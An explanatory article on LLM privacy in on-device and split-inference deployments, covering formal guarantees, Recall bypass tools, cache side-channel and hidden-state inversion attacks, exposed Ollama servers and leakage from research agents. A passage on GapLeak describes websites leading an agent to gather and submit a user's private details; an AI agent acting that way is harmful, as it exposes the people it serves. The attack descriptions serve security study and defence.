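# On-Device Privacy and Formal Guarantees in LLM Deployment: What Keeping Raw Data Local Does and Does Not Protect

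## Where an LLM runs, what leaves the device, and the kinds of privacy guarantee

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text and computes what text is likely to come next. The largest models run in data centres, so the user's phone or laptop sends the prompt over the internet and the provider's machines send back a reply. The provider therefore holds the prompt in readable form. On-device designs avoid this by running some or all of the model on hardware that the user controls. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from ordinary products, Chrome's small built-in model for summarising text and the models that Apple runs on its own devices.

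The usual promise is that raw text never leaves the device. Even when this is true, the receiver may be able to work out the text from what does leave, such as long lists of numbers computed from it. Architectural privacy is protection that comes from where the computation happens. A formal guarantee is a mathematical statement that limits what an observer can learn, under stated assumptions. Much of the confusion about private AI comes from mistaking architectural privacy for a formal guarantee.

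### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, and they process a prompt in the same sequence of steps. When a user types a question about a blood test, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Mistral 7B, a mid-sized model whose weights (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Converting the text to numbers doesn't keep it private, because anyone with the vocabulary list can convert them back.

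The software then fetches the row for each token from the model's embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. In *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to divide this work between a device and a cloud server. They write the step as h₀ = E_tok(u) + E_pos(p) + E_type(t), where u stands for the token numbers and the last two terms add information about each token's position and type.

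The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Mistral 7B. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current one and then transforms the result. A token's hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers the model holds for it between two layers. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that a hidden state in Mistral 7B has 4,096 entries and takes up about 8 kilobytes. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore becomes about 800 kilobytes of hidden states, more than a thousand times the size of the text. This size gives no reason to assume that the text is gone, though it does not prove that the hidden states still contain it.

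After the last layer, a large matrix called the output head turns the final hidden state into one score for every vocabulary entry. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker. Each layer keeps some intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. If a server runs some of the layers, it usually stores the cache for those layers too, as in both Cunningham's system and Li and colleagues'. The server then holds intermediate results from earlier in the conversation as well as the data currently being sent to it.

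### Where to cut, and what then crosses

A designer can divide this sequence between device and server at almost any step. An ordinary cloud service runs every step on the server, and a fully local model runs every step on the device. In split inference, the device runs some layers of one model, the server runs the rest, and only hidden states travel between them. *PrivTune* (2025) writes this as F(x) = g(f(x)), where the device computes h = f(x) from the text x and sends h to the server, which computes g(h). Privacy then depends on how much h reveals about x, and *PrivTune* warns that h can leak the content of the text "with high fidelity".

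The weakest place to split the model is straight after the embedding lookup. Each vector still corresponds to a single vocabulary entry, so sending the vectors is like using a substitution cipher whose codebook is the embedding table, which anyone can download if the model is published. Li and colleagues' device sends its vectors at about this point. It keeps some customised weights local, which makes reconstruction harder, but Li and colleagues explicitly disclaim any formal guarantee.

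A server that holds the output head generates the reply and can read it. Many designs therefore split the model into three parts and keep the first and last on the device. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a split for the 32-layer LLaMA2-chat-7B, in which the device keeps the embedding table, the first two layers, the last two layers and the output head, while the server runs the 28 layers in between. Cunningham divides Mistral 7B in the same way.

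The three-part cut is even more important for fine-tuning, which means further training on a user's own examples. To measure the model's error, some machine must compare each prediction with the correct answer, or label. For a language model, the label at each position is the next token of the text. A two-part cut sends these labels to the server. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they encode the complete raw text, which the split was meant to withhold. The three-part cut keeps the labels on the device but doubles the traffic.

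Even careful designs leave privacy gaps. In Li and colleagues' system, the prompt never leaves the device as text, but the reply does. The device chooses each token of the reply and sends it to the cloud with a few guesses at the tokens that follow, which the cloud checks to save time.

Other arrangements send different data. A small local model can rewrite a prompt, for example by masking names, before a cloud model receives it. A search tool can send a text embedding, a single vector that represents a whole passage. (This is different from the embedding table, which has a row per token.) Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that "on-device" search that transmits these vectors has different privacy properties from fully local search, and product descriptions often fail to distinguish the two.

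Federated learning trains a shared model on data from many users. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) quotes an earlier definition, before proposing a new one, in which each participant's raw data stays in local storage and only "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation" leave. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes the process for Google's phone keyboard. In each round, hundreds to thousands of phones download the current model, train it briefly on their own data and upload the changes, which the server averages. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, reports that a curious collector can extract whole training examples from one user's update. Companies that want only usage figures can collect a short randomised report from each device instead of a model update.

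| Arrangement | What crosses to the server |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud service | The prompt, as text |
| Fully local model | Nothing |
| Split inference | Hidden states; in some designs, reply tokens |
| Split fine-tuning | Hidden states and, in a three-part cut, gradients (the corrections that training computes); in a two-part cut, labels |
| Local filter before a cloud model | Rewritten text |
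| Remote search by vector | A text embedding for each query |
| Federated learning | Model updates |
| Usage statistics | Randomised reports |

### Four kinds of protection

Architectural protection relies only on keeping certain data inside a boundary. If the software works as described, that data does not cross the boundary, but nothing has been proved about the data that does. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues tested 285 legal and clinical queries and found that sending only text embeddings exposed 0% of the queries' tokens. This figure measures only what was sent. They note that the method is not a formal guarantee, because an attacker can partly reconstruct queries from the embeddings.

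Statistical protection means differential privacy (DP), which adds enough random noise that one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. A number called epsilon determines that factor, and a smaller epsilon means a stronger guarantee. In local DP, the device adds the noise before it sends anything, so the user need not trust the server. If a central server adds the noise instead, it must first hold the raw data. Near and Darais (2023) warn that a breach of that raw data would "completely nullify" the guarantee, in the draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that the US standards institute NIST finalised in March 2025.

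Cryptographic protection relies on secret keys, hard mathematical problems, or several parties not pooling what they hold. The two main forms here are homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot decrypt. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties jointly compute a result without learning each other's inputs, as if a trusted third party had computed it for them.

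Hardware-attested protection depends on trusting a chip and its manufacturer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, and attestation is a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software running there. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) cautions that attestation typically proves only that a particular program is running. Someone still has to show that the program handles the data properly.

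DP limits how much an output depends on any one person. It is a formal guarantee but not encryption, so anyone who receives the output can read it. Cryptography hides the inputs from anyone without the key, but the exact answer it delivers may itself be revealing. Brandão and Peralta, in *Privacy-Enhancing Cryptography to Complement Differential Privacy*, show why people combine the two. In their example, two hospitals have 123 and 85 patients aged 31 to 60 with some condition, but some patients appear in both lists, and the true total is 172. If each hospital publishes its own noisy DP count, a researcher who adds them overshoots by about 20%, mostly because of double counting. The hospitals can instead use cryptography to count the distinct patients without showing each other their lists, then add DP noise to limit what the published total reveals about any patient. This reduces the error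 to about 2%.

Cunningham calls the privacy of the split design "architectural" and describes it as weaker than both cryptographic and hardware-attested privacy. That ranking is fair for what the server can see, but Cunningham also says homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation prevent "any information leakage", which overstates their protection. *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?*, guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, separates input privacy (the party doing the computation cannot see the data) from output privacy (the result does not reveal information about people). Multi-party computation and TEEs provide only input privacy. Homomorphic encryption provides input privacy in some cases, depending on who holds the key, but not output privacy. Differential privacy provides only output privacy. Federated learning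 provides neither, because its protection is architectural unless a designer adds something to it.

Which of the two guarantees a user needs depends on who receives the result. When one person asks a question and only that person reads the answer, almost all the privacy risk is on the input side. When a company trains a model on thousands of people's messages and then distributes it, the model itself is also a risk, because anyone with access can probe it for information about those messages.

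### Who is watching, and with which weights

Researchers most often assume an honest-but-curious server, whose operator runs the agreed software and returns correct results but tries to learn from everything the server receives. Qin and colleagues consider this realistic for LLM training, where departing from the protocol would waste expensive computation. An intruder who copies the server's logs poses much the same threat.

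A malicious server breaks the protocol. Cunningham mentions that such a server could send back corrupted hidden states to poison the model's output, or use timing to identify queries, but the system does not defend against either attack. Users often cannot tell whether a server is following the protocol. *Federated Learning in Practice* notes that current federated systems offer little means of verifying what the server does.

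A network eavesdropper is the easiest observer to stop. Li and colleagues encrypt everything sent between device and cloud, so someone tapping the connection gets nothing readable, but the cloud decrypts the data to compute on it. A product described as "encrypted" may protect data only in transit.

Even when no data leaves the device, a malicious program on it may be able to read the documents, queries and interaction logs that a fully local system stores there. The last observer is the recipient of a trained model, who never sees the training data but can query the model or examine its weights. *Privacy considerations for LLMs and other AI models* (Nie, Dave and Lewis, 2025) lists the resulting threats, including the model repeating personal details and membership inference, or working out whether a given person's data was in the training set. For this reason, Gboard's engineers reserve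 their strongest anonymisation, formal differential privacy (DP), for the models sent to users' phones.

How much an observer can do with hidden states depends heavily on what it knows about the on-device layers that produced them. White-box access means knowing those layers' exact weights. With an off-the-shelf model, whose weights anyone can download, the server has white-box access from the start unless the user has changed the local layers. *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (2025) uses the term black-box access for an attacker who has the transmitted vectors and some knowledge of the server's part of the model, but not the device's weights.

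Qin and colleagues define an intermediate case, semi-white-box access, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and the original weights from which the user began fine-tuning, but not the exact weights at any point since. This is common in practice because the original weights are often public, and the company running the server may well have supplied them. The attacker may also have other text to practise on, whether or not it resembles the victim's.

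A claim that a system keeps its users' text private is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what leaves the device, who sees it and what they know about the model's weights, and what, if anything, limits what they can infer from it.

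## Running the whole model on the device

When the whole model runs on the user's own hardware, no AI company receives the prompt. Whatever its privacy policy says, a company therefore cannot read the prompt, keep it, train later models on it or hand it over under a court order, as a cloud provider could. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, cite Samsung, which banned employees from using generative AI tools in 2023 after confidential company data reached a cloud model. A local model would have kept that data inside the company.

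However, the prompts and replies remain on the device, and a court can order the owner to hand it over. If the user has fine-tuned the model on personal files, the weights may contain personal data too.

### Checking that nothing leaves

A user can check part of the claim in a few minutes by downloading the model, turning off every network connection and asking a question. If a reply still arrives, the device must have computed it. Of the five search designs that Zerhoudi and colleagues compare, only the fully local one works completely offline.

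This test doesn't show what the app does once the connection returns. An app can save prompts while offline and upload them after reconnecting. It can also run a local model while offline but send harder questions to a cloud model when it's online.

A longer test is to reconnect and watch the app's traffic for several days. The user will see which servers the app contacted and how much it sent, but usually not the content, because apps normally encrypt their connections. Blocking the app permanently with a firewall is safer because the user doesn't have to interpret any traffic. But another program, such as the operating system's crash reporter, could still send out some of the data.

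### Other programs on the same machine

Malware that controls the operating system can generally read whatever the user can read. Attackers often need much less access, as in the case of Microsoft's Recall, a Windows 11 feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search the results on the PC. In June 2024 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that copied the screenshots out of an unencrypted database, and Microsoft put the launch on hold.

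Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025 with a new design. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, the company encrypted the database, required a Windows Hello login (a face, fingerprint or PIN check) and moved sensitive operations into an enclave, an isolated area of memory that the rest of Windows should not be able to read. Hagenah considers the encryption and the enclave sound. But the user has to see the screenshots, so a program outside the enclave receives them decrypted and displays them.

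In 2026 Hagenah published TotalRecall Reloaded, a tool that attacks that display program. It inserts its own code into the program, waits for the user to log in and then requests the data through Recall's normal interfaces. It needs no administrator rights. Hagenah described the protection of the stored data as strong but the program beside it as weak.

Microsoft reviewed the report for a month and decided that it did not describe a vulnerability. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks* quotes David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, who called the behaviour "consistent with intended protections and existing controls". That may describe the design correctly, since the malicious program runs with the user's own permissions, but a user who installs one bad download can still expose a long record of everything on their screen. GeekWire (2026) reports that attackers have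 already written malware to collect Recall's screenshots. Hagenah also found a way to extract screenshots and some metadata without any Windows Hello login, which is harder to defend as intended behaviour.

One remedy is to record less. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes an app Microsoft is testing that saves only the content a user selects. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) calls it a cloud program, which suggests that this smaller record would be stored on Microsoft's servers. A user choosing between Recall and this app would weigh how much data the software collects against where it stores it. The same choice arises with any local assistant that saves chat histories or indexes the user's documents.

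### Reading a local model through the processor's cache

Another program may be able to recover text from a local model without opening any of its files. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that several programs share. One program can't read another's data there, but it can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache the other program has just used. Researchers call this indirect leak a side channel.

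Gao and colleagues used it to watch the embedding table, where each token has its own row. Their spy program opens the same model file as the victim, so both programs share one copy in memory. It then repeatedly clears a row from the cache and times how long the row takes to reload. A fast load means the model has just read that row, which identifies the token. The model also looks up each token it generates before producing the next one, so the method captures replies as well as prompts.

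The spy program can work out the order of the reply's tokens from the timing. Prompt tokens go through the table in a batch, so it recovers them out of order. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to reorder them, using the recovered reply as context. On average, the reconstructed replies differed from the originals by 5.2% and the prompts by 17.3%, measured by edit distance (the share of the text someone would have to change to correct it). The spy program needs no special permissions and could pass as a harmless app in an ordinary app store.

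The attack works only if the main processor performs the embedding lookup and the two programs can share the model file. Gao and colleagues report that popular software performs the lookup on the main processor by default. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) counter that a model small enough to fit on the graphics card usually keeps its embedding table there too, which prevents this attack.

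Their own attack targets a later step that every local model needs, converting each output token number back into text. This step normally runs on the main processor, and each token's text stays at a fixed place in memory while the program runs. The spy first detects when a conversion happens by watching the shared program code. It then quickly fills the 64 sections of the processor's innermost cache with its own data and checks where the victim has replaced that data.

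Thousands of tokens map onto those 64 sections, so a classifier that guessed the token from a single measurement was right less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues therefore grouped similar measurements under a common symbol and trained a language model to translate sequences of symbols into plausible text. The spy collects training examples by sending its own prompts to the local model, and 250 prompts over about six minutes were enough. It can do this because Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts prompts from any program on the same machine.

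In controlled tests, an AI judge rated 57% to 87% of the reconstructed general-chat replies as equivalent in meaning to the originals, and 60% to 93% of the medical ones. These figures are probably too high for two reasons. The judge was lenient and accepted a reconstruction that changed "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" to "Cyanobacteria and fungi". The controlled tests also matched cache measurements to existing texts instead of recording a live conversation. When Weiss and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, a widely used local agent, as it ran, the success rate for reply openings was 30%, compared with 62% in the comparable controlled test.

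Even 30% is a serious leak for someone discussing a diagnosis. The attack depends on a feature that lets two programs share one processor core. Turning it off blocks the attack but can reduce performance by 25% to 35%, and most consumer PCs leave the feature on. Restarting the model or shuffling its token table only forces the attacker to collect new training examples.

### Android's on-device AI seal

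Android normally keeps apps apart by running each one in a sandbox. The operating system enforces those sandboxes, so an attacker who takes it over can get past them. In October 2026 Google introduced Android on-device AI seal (AISeal) to protect personal data even in that case. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) explains that AISeal puts the data in a protected virtual machine, a small separate system that runs beside Android on the same chip. The pKVM hypervisor, a layer of software beneath both systems, prevents Android from reading the virtual machine's memory.

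The virtual machine can hold an encrypted database of the user's messages, calendar and other personal context, and the agents that use it. In Ang and Jiang's example, an assistant looks up the user's appointments and summarises them entirely inside the virtual machine, and outbound controls let only the final answer return to Android. Running the language model there too is the protection most relevant to prompts, but it is not yet available and depends on "future integrations" with AICore, Android's service for on-device models.

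This goes further than ordinary app sandboxing, because an attacker would need more than control of Android to copy the whole database. The user still has to trust the hypervisor, the chip underneath it and the code inside the virtual machine, which several AI services share. The outbound controls also have to correctly identify what counts as a final answer. An agent that returned a whole email thread in reply to a simple question would undo much of this protection.

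Android also displays the answers, so a compromised Android could read every one it receives. If it could pass off its own requests as the user's, it could request more. Hagenah attacked Recall at the corresponding point, where protected data has to leave the vault for the user to see it. The original emails and messages presumably also remain in their ordinary apps. Isolating memory doesn't automatically stop cache-timing attacks either, because the second stage of Weiss and colleagues' attack needs no shared memory. They tested Intel PCs, so their results don't show whether a similar attack would work on a phone.

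On a phone, hardware isolation is meant to protect the owner's data from the phone's own operating system. Data centres use it similarly to keep out the cloud provider.

### Local servers that anyone can reach

Software such as Ollama runs as a small server that takes prompts from other programs and returns replies. By default it accepts connections only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne with Censys, which scans the internet, reports 175,108 different Ollama hosts reachable from the internet over 293 days, in 130 countries. Many appeared only briefly, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

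Anyone who finds such a server can use its model for free. The greater privacy risk comes from the tools its owner has connected to it. Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or query other systems. If one of those tools searches the owner's files, a stranger can ask the model to summarise them.

A software flaw can expose the prompts themselves. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes one that Ollama has since fixed. An attacker uploaded a model file with its size greatly overstated. When Ollama processed the file, it read past the end into nearby memory and copied the contents into a new model. The attacker then had Ollama send that model to another server. The attack required three requests and no password. The stolen memory could include other users' prompts, chat histories and access keys.

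Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed. It also states that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, but SentinelOne and Weiss et al. both report that it does not. An owner should check the setting on their own machine, especially if someone else installed the software.

Crash reports often include a copy of part of a program's memory, and Cyera's findings show that a local model server's memory can hold prompts in readable form. A developer who collects these reports to fix bugs could therefore receive private text without intending to.

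Telemetry, the usage data that an app sends to its developer, reveals less in any single message but accumulates over time. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that click logs and navigation events give platforms a detailed picture of users' behaviour. That work did not concern local language models, but an app that runs its model locally can still collect the same data.

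### Agents that carry private content out

A local model that only answers questions doesn't need network access, but an agent that searches the web does. Its searches depend on the user's request and the private files it has read, so they can leak information about both. Neither an enclave nor a malware scanner will stop this leak, because it is part of the agent's normal operation.

Jeong and colleagues studied what an internet provider can learn from a research agent running on a user's own machine. The provider can see which sites the agent contacts and when, but can't read the encrypted pages. The agents visited 70 to 140 sites in a short burst for each question. The attacker ran similar agents on invented questions, recorded which sites they visited, and trained a model to infer the question from the sites. The model's guesses recovered over 73% of the original prompts' content, as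 measured by purpose and subject matter. After several sessions, the attack could also infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits, such as gender or political ideology.

The attack relies on the user having no VPN and the internet provider being able to see site names. Encrypted name lookups can partly hide those names. A VPN hides the sites from the internet provider but reveals them to the VPN company. Adding decoy searches or restricting the agent to fewer sites reduced the attack's effectiveness by an average of 29%.

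A search company sees more, because it receives the queries as text. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to combine private company documents with web searches. In the paper's example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a grocer called Lee's Market, then searches for something else involving the figure 15%. An observer who sees all three queries can guess that Lee's traffic grew by 15%, although no single query contains that fact.

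In these tests, an AI observer that saw only the queries of a 4-billion-parameter model at least partly recovered private information in 34.0% of tasks. Instructing the model to protect private information reduced this to 25.5%. Training it only to complete more tasks raised leakage to 51.8%, partly because the model learned to search more. When Gurung and colleagues also penalised revealing queries during training, leakage fell to 6.5% and the model kept almost all of its improvement on the tasks. It still searched the web often, but named the company in far fewer queries.

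These percentages depend on the observer. On a sample of 100 tasks, a stronger observer found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's runs, about twice the 7.3% that the original observer found on the same sample. The training reduced leakage but set no limit on what a better observer might infer. However, the tests gave the observer every query from one task in order, with no other traffic mixed in, and a real search company may not receive the queries in such a convenient form.

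Websites can also try to extract private information from an agent. *GapLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which a site's form requires information the user never supplied. The agent searches other sources it can reach, such as the user's email, and collects unrelated private details as well. The site also includes optional fields with text suggesting that more information would help, and the agent may fill them with these details. The best defence is probably to limit what the agent can open, since it can't submit details it has never read.

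### Local software that reports on its user

Local software can also be designed to report on its user. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) partly on people's own phones. EFF, a US digital rights group, describes two systems. One would have compared photos being uploaded to Apple's iCloud storage with a database of known abuse images. The other would have used machine learning to find sexually explicit images on children's phones and notify their parents.

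Part of the case for scanning on the phone was privacy, since Apple could find known abuse images without examining everyone's photos on its servers. Child-safety campaigners put more weight on finding and removing the images. MacRumors reported that the Heat Initiative later demanded that Apple "detect, report, and remove" such material from iCloud. If a company can't or won't check the photos it stores, abuse images may keep circulating there undetected.

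The cryptographer Matthew Green called the plan a bad idea before Apple announced it, and EFF argued that no version of on-device scanning was compatible with Apple's privacy promises. Apple paused the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports that Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy, explained the decision that year, writing that scanning could give data thieves new openings, lead to "bulk surveillance" and create pressure to search encrypted messages as well.

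The critics' main argument holds even if the matching is perfectly accurate. Whoever controls the list of forbidden images decides what the phone reports, and the phone's owner can't inspect that list. A government could demand that political images be added while the scan still runs on the phone. Defenders can fairly reply that this misuse was hypothetical while the abuse images were real. Neither argument depends on whether the scan runs on a phone or a server. Local computation limits who holds the raw data but not what the software reports. A local language model would make such reporting more flexible, because it could flag messages by their meaning, whereas Apple's photo system could only match known images.

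### What a phone or laptop can run

Keeping everything local mainly limits what the system can search and how large a model it can run. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested document search on an Apple laptop with 16 GB of memory. On a standard ranking measure where 1 is perfect, the search scored 0.990 for 1,000 documents, 0.910 for 100,000 and 0.736 for a million. Most people's own files fit comfortably within that range. But a local system can't search the live web without sending queries out, and doing so makes the leaks that Gurung and colleagues measured possible.

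The same laptop also wrote answers from the documents it found. A local model with 7 billion parameters (individual weights) came within 4 points of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a cloud model, on answer quality. The comparison favors local models, because gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 that is far behind the best cloud models of late 2026. Only 147 of the test questions had reference answers to score against.

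Longer tasks are harder for small models. In Gurung and colleagues' tests, a 4-billion-parameter model answered every step correctly in 48.7% of the research tasks. Training it for that kind of work raised this to 59.3%, but it still failed about two tasks in five.

Memory limits which models can run entirely on a device. People who run models at home usually compress each parameter to 4 bits, which accounted for 72% of the compression formats that SentinelOne observed. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 3.5 GB and fit easily on an ordinary laptop. The small models now built into phones and browsers have roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters and need at most about 2 GB. A trillion-parameter model, the scale that Zerhoudi and colleagues associate with cloud systems, would need about 500 GB. Using a model that large without sending the prompt to a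 server as text requires running only part of the model on the device.

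## Splitting one model between the device and a server

Split inference lets a device use a model that is too large for its memory by sending hidden states to a server, which runs most of the layers. In tests with off-the-shelf models, researchers have repeatedly recovered almost the entire prompt from the hidden states the server receives.

### How a split model produces a reply

Cunningham built a working system that applies the three-part cut to Mistral 7B. A gaming graphics card on the user's side runs the first two layers (0 and 1) and the last two (30 and 31), and a rented data-centre card runs layers 2 to 29.

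To generate a token, the device looks up the embedding of the latest token, runs layers 0 and 1, and sends the resulting hidden state to the server. The server runs its 28 layers and sends back another hidden state of the same size, about 8 kilobytes. The device then runs the last two layers and the output head, picks the next token and starts again. The device sends the hidden states for the whole prompt in a single batch at the start, but each token of the reply normally needs its own round trip.

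Most of the time needed to generate text with a split model is network delay. On a connection with a round trip of about 78 milliseconds, each token took 120 milliseconds, including 77 of network delay. This is 8.3 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Guessing a few tokens ahead and checking them in one round trip raised the speed to about 9 tokens a second, or 13 to 17 with a different cloud provider.

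Splitting doesn't make the model less capable, because the two machines together do the same calculation as one. But it makes little sense for Mistral 7B, because the same gaming card can run the whole model at about 39 tokens a second without sending data anywhere. The case for splitting depends on larger models. Cunningham estimates that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would need about 9 GB of memory on the device and produce 6 or 7 tokens a second, while a 405-billion-parameter one would need 20 to 36 GB and produce 3 to 5 tokens a second. These are projections, since the largest model Cunningham ran had 12 billion parameters.

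### What 8 kilobytes could reveal

Each hidden state in Mistral 7B contains 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits. The device therefore sends more than 4,000 times as much data as is needed to identify the token.

This makes recovery plausible but doesn't prove it's possible. The bit count measures only how much a message could hold, so a device that sent 65,536 random bits would reveal nothing. A hidden state also has to hold information about earlier tokens and about what might come next, which could in principle displace information about the current token.

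In practice, a token is still easy to identify from the hidden state at its position. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, compared two sentences that differed only in one word, "dog" or "cat". After the first layer, the hidden states differed far more at that word than at any later position, even though the later states also depend on it. An attacker can therefore learn a lot from each hidden state separately.

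Cunningham tested a simple attack of this kind, using a small neural network that predicts a token from a single hidden state. Cunningham trained the network on about 880 hidden states with known tokens and tested it on another 221. With two local layers on the input side, its top prediction was right 58.8% of the time. Accuracy was about 44% with four local layers, 45% with six and 34.8% with eight. Always predicting common words would have scored about 3% to 5%.

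The test set was so small that results varied by about 10 percentage points either way between runs. The overall decline is probably real, but the differences between four, six and eight layers could easily be due to chance.

Cunningham calls these figures a lower bound on the vulnerability, because a better attacker would recover more. The network guessed each token in isolation, so it couldn't use the surrounding words to correct an unlikely guess. It also trained on only 880 examples, which cover at most 880 of the 32,000 tokens, and it had no way to learn what the others look like. An attacker with a copy of the device's layers could produce millions of examples by running ordinary text through them.

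Luo and colleagues considered an attacker who runs one of the system's servers and also uses the system as an ordinary customer. Such an attacker can match their own text to the hidden states it produces. The attacker recovered over 90% of tokens with unlimited queries and some sample text, and typically more than 50% with few queries and no sample text.

### Searching for the prompt with ActInv

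A server that has the device's exact weights can skip training and search for a prompt that would have produced the hidden states it received. Trying every possible prompt would take far too long, so Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, search among embeddings. An attacker can adjust an embedding's numbers gradually, which isn't possible with a word.

Their attack, ActInv, has two steps. Let f stand for the device's layers after the embedding lookup, h for the hidden states that the server received, and e for a set of trial embeddings, one per token. The attacker first looks for the trial embeddings that come closest to reproducing h:

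e* = argmin over e of Dist(f(e), h)

The attacker then compares each optimised embedding with the rows of the embedding table, E, and picks the token with the nearest row:

token j = argmin over v of Dist(e*ⱼ, Eᵥ)

The search starts from randomly chosen rows of the table. At each step the attacker runs the trial embeddings through the device's layers, measures how far the result is from h, and calculates how to change each number in the embeddings slightly to reduce that distance. Fan and Wang repeat this 2,000 times, though most of the improvement comes in the first 1,000 steps.

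The researchers tested ActInv on general questions and on patients' messages to doctors, with five layers on the device. Precision (the share of recovered tokens that were correct) and recall (the share of original tokens recovered) were both above 98% for all six Qwen3 models, which ranged from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The weakest result was recall of about 92%, for the smallest Falcon3 model. Larger models generally leaked slightly more than smaller ones.

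Fan and Wang give two different times for the attack. In their text they estimate about 40 seconds for a 100-token prompt on one gaming GPU, but their comparison with other attacks lists 7.2 minutes per prompt. The longer figure is probably more accurate, because they report 0.2 seconds per token for every 100 steps, which comes to almost seven minutes for 100 tokens and 2,000 steps. At either speed, a server operator could practically attack selected users, but reading everyone's prompts would take a lot of computing time.

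The comparison used Qwen3-8B and scored each attack by the average of precision and recall:

| Attack | Score | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' trained classifier | 43.1% | 0.2 minutes, after training |
| Token Basis Selection, a search designed for deep layers | 88.3% | 7.4 minutes |
| A search guided by a second language model | 98.5% | 9.6 minutes |
| ActInv | 99.5% | 7.2 minutes |
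| SipIt, on prompts cut to a tenth of their length | 99.7% | 4.9 minutes |
| ActInv, on the same shortened prompts | 99.7% | 0.8 minutes |

ActInv is the simplest of the accurate attacks, which is the more worrying part of the result. It needs neither a second language model nor knowledge of what people tend to write. Luo and colleagues' classifier did much worse here than in their own tests, which used different models, so any single recovery rate reflects the test as much as the attack.

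### Why different prompts give different hidden states

SipIt comes from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, in which Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts can't produce the same hidden states. The function that maps a prompt x to its full set of hidden states H(x) is injective, meaning that H(x) = H(x′) only when x = x′. The result covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for LLMs, under certain conditions. It holds "almost surely", meaning that exceptions have probability zero.

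Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, state the theorem for the model's last layer, but it must also hold for earlier layers. Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so two prompts with identical hidden states at layer 2 would also have identical ones at the last layer, which the theorem rules out. The exact hidden states therefore determine the prompt completely, wherever the designer splits the model.

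This rules out one common defence of split inference, that the layers discard the exact wording and keep only the general meaning. But the theorem doesn't show that anyone can recover the prompt. Encryption with a fixed key is also injective, since each encrypted message corresponds to only one original, but it's secure because reversing it without the key is too hard. In a split model, the device's weights play a similar role to the key, and anyone can get the weights of an off-the-shelf model.

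The theorem also applies to exact numbers, but real systems round them, and a device can add noise. Two prompts could have hidden states that differ by less than the rounding error. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens often.

SipIt recovers the prompt one token at a time. At each position, the attacker adjusts a trial embedding and tests the nearest real token. If that token doesn't reproduce the hidden state, the attacker rules it out and tries another. Słowikowski and Majewski ran SipIt on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It recovered all 100 of their ten-token prompts exactly, taking 0.65 seconds per token.

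The theorem does not guarantee that ActInv will recover a prompt exactly, although Fan and Wang argue that it does. The theorem applies to comparisons between real prompts, while ActInv searches among arbitrary lists of numbers, most of which don't correspond to any token. Słowikowski and Majewski, whose attack searches in a similar way, sometimes found trial embeddings that closely matched the hidden state but led to the wrong token. Testing more of the nearby tokens usually fixed this, raising the share of prompts recovered perfectly from 66.9% to 97.5%.

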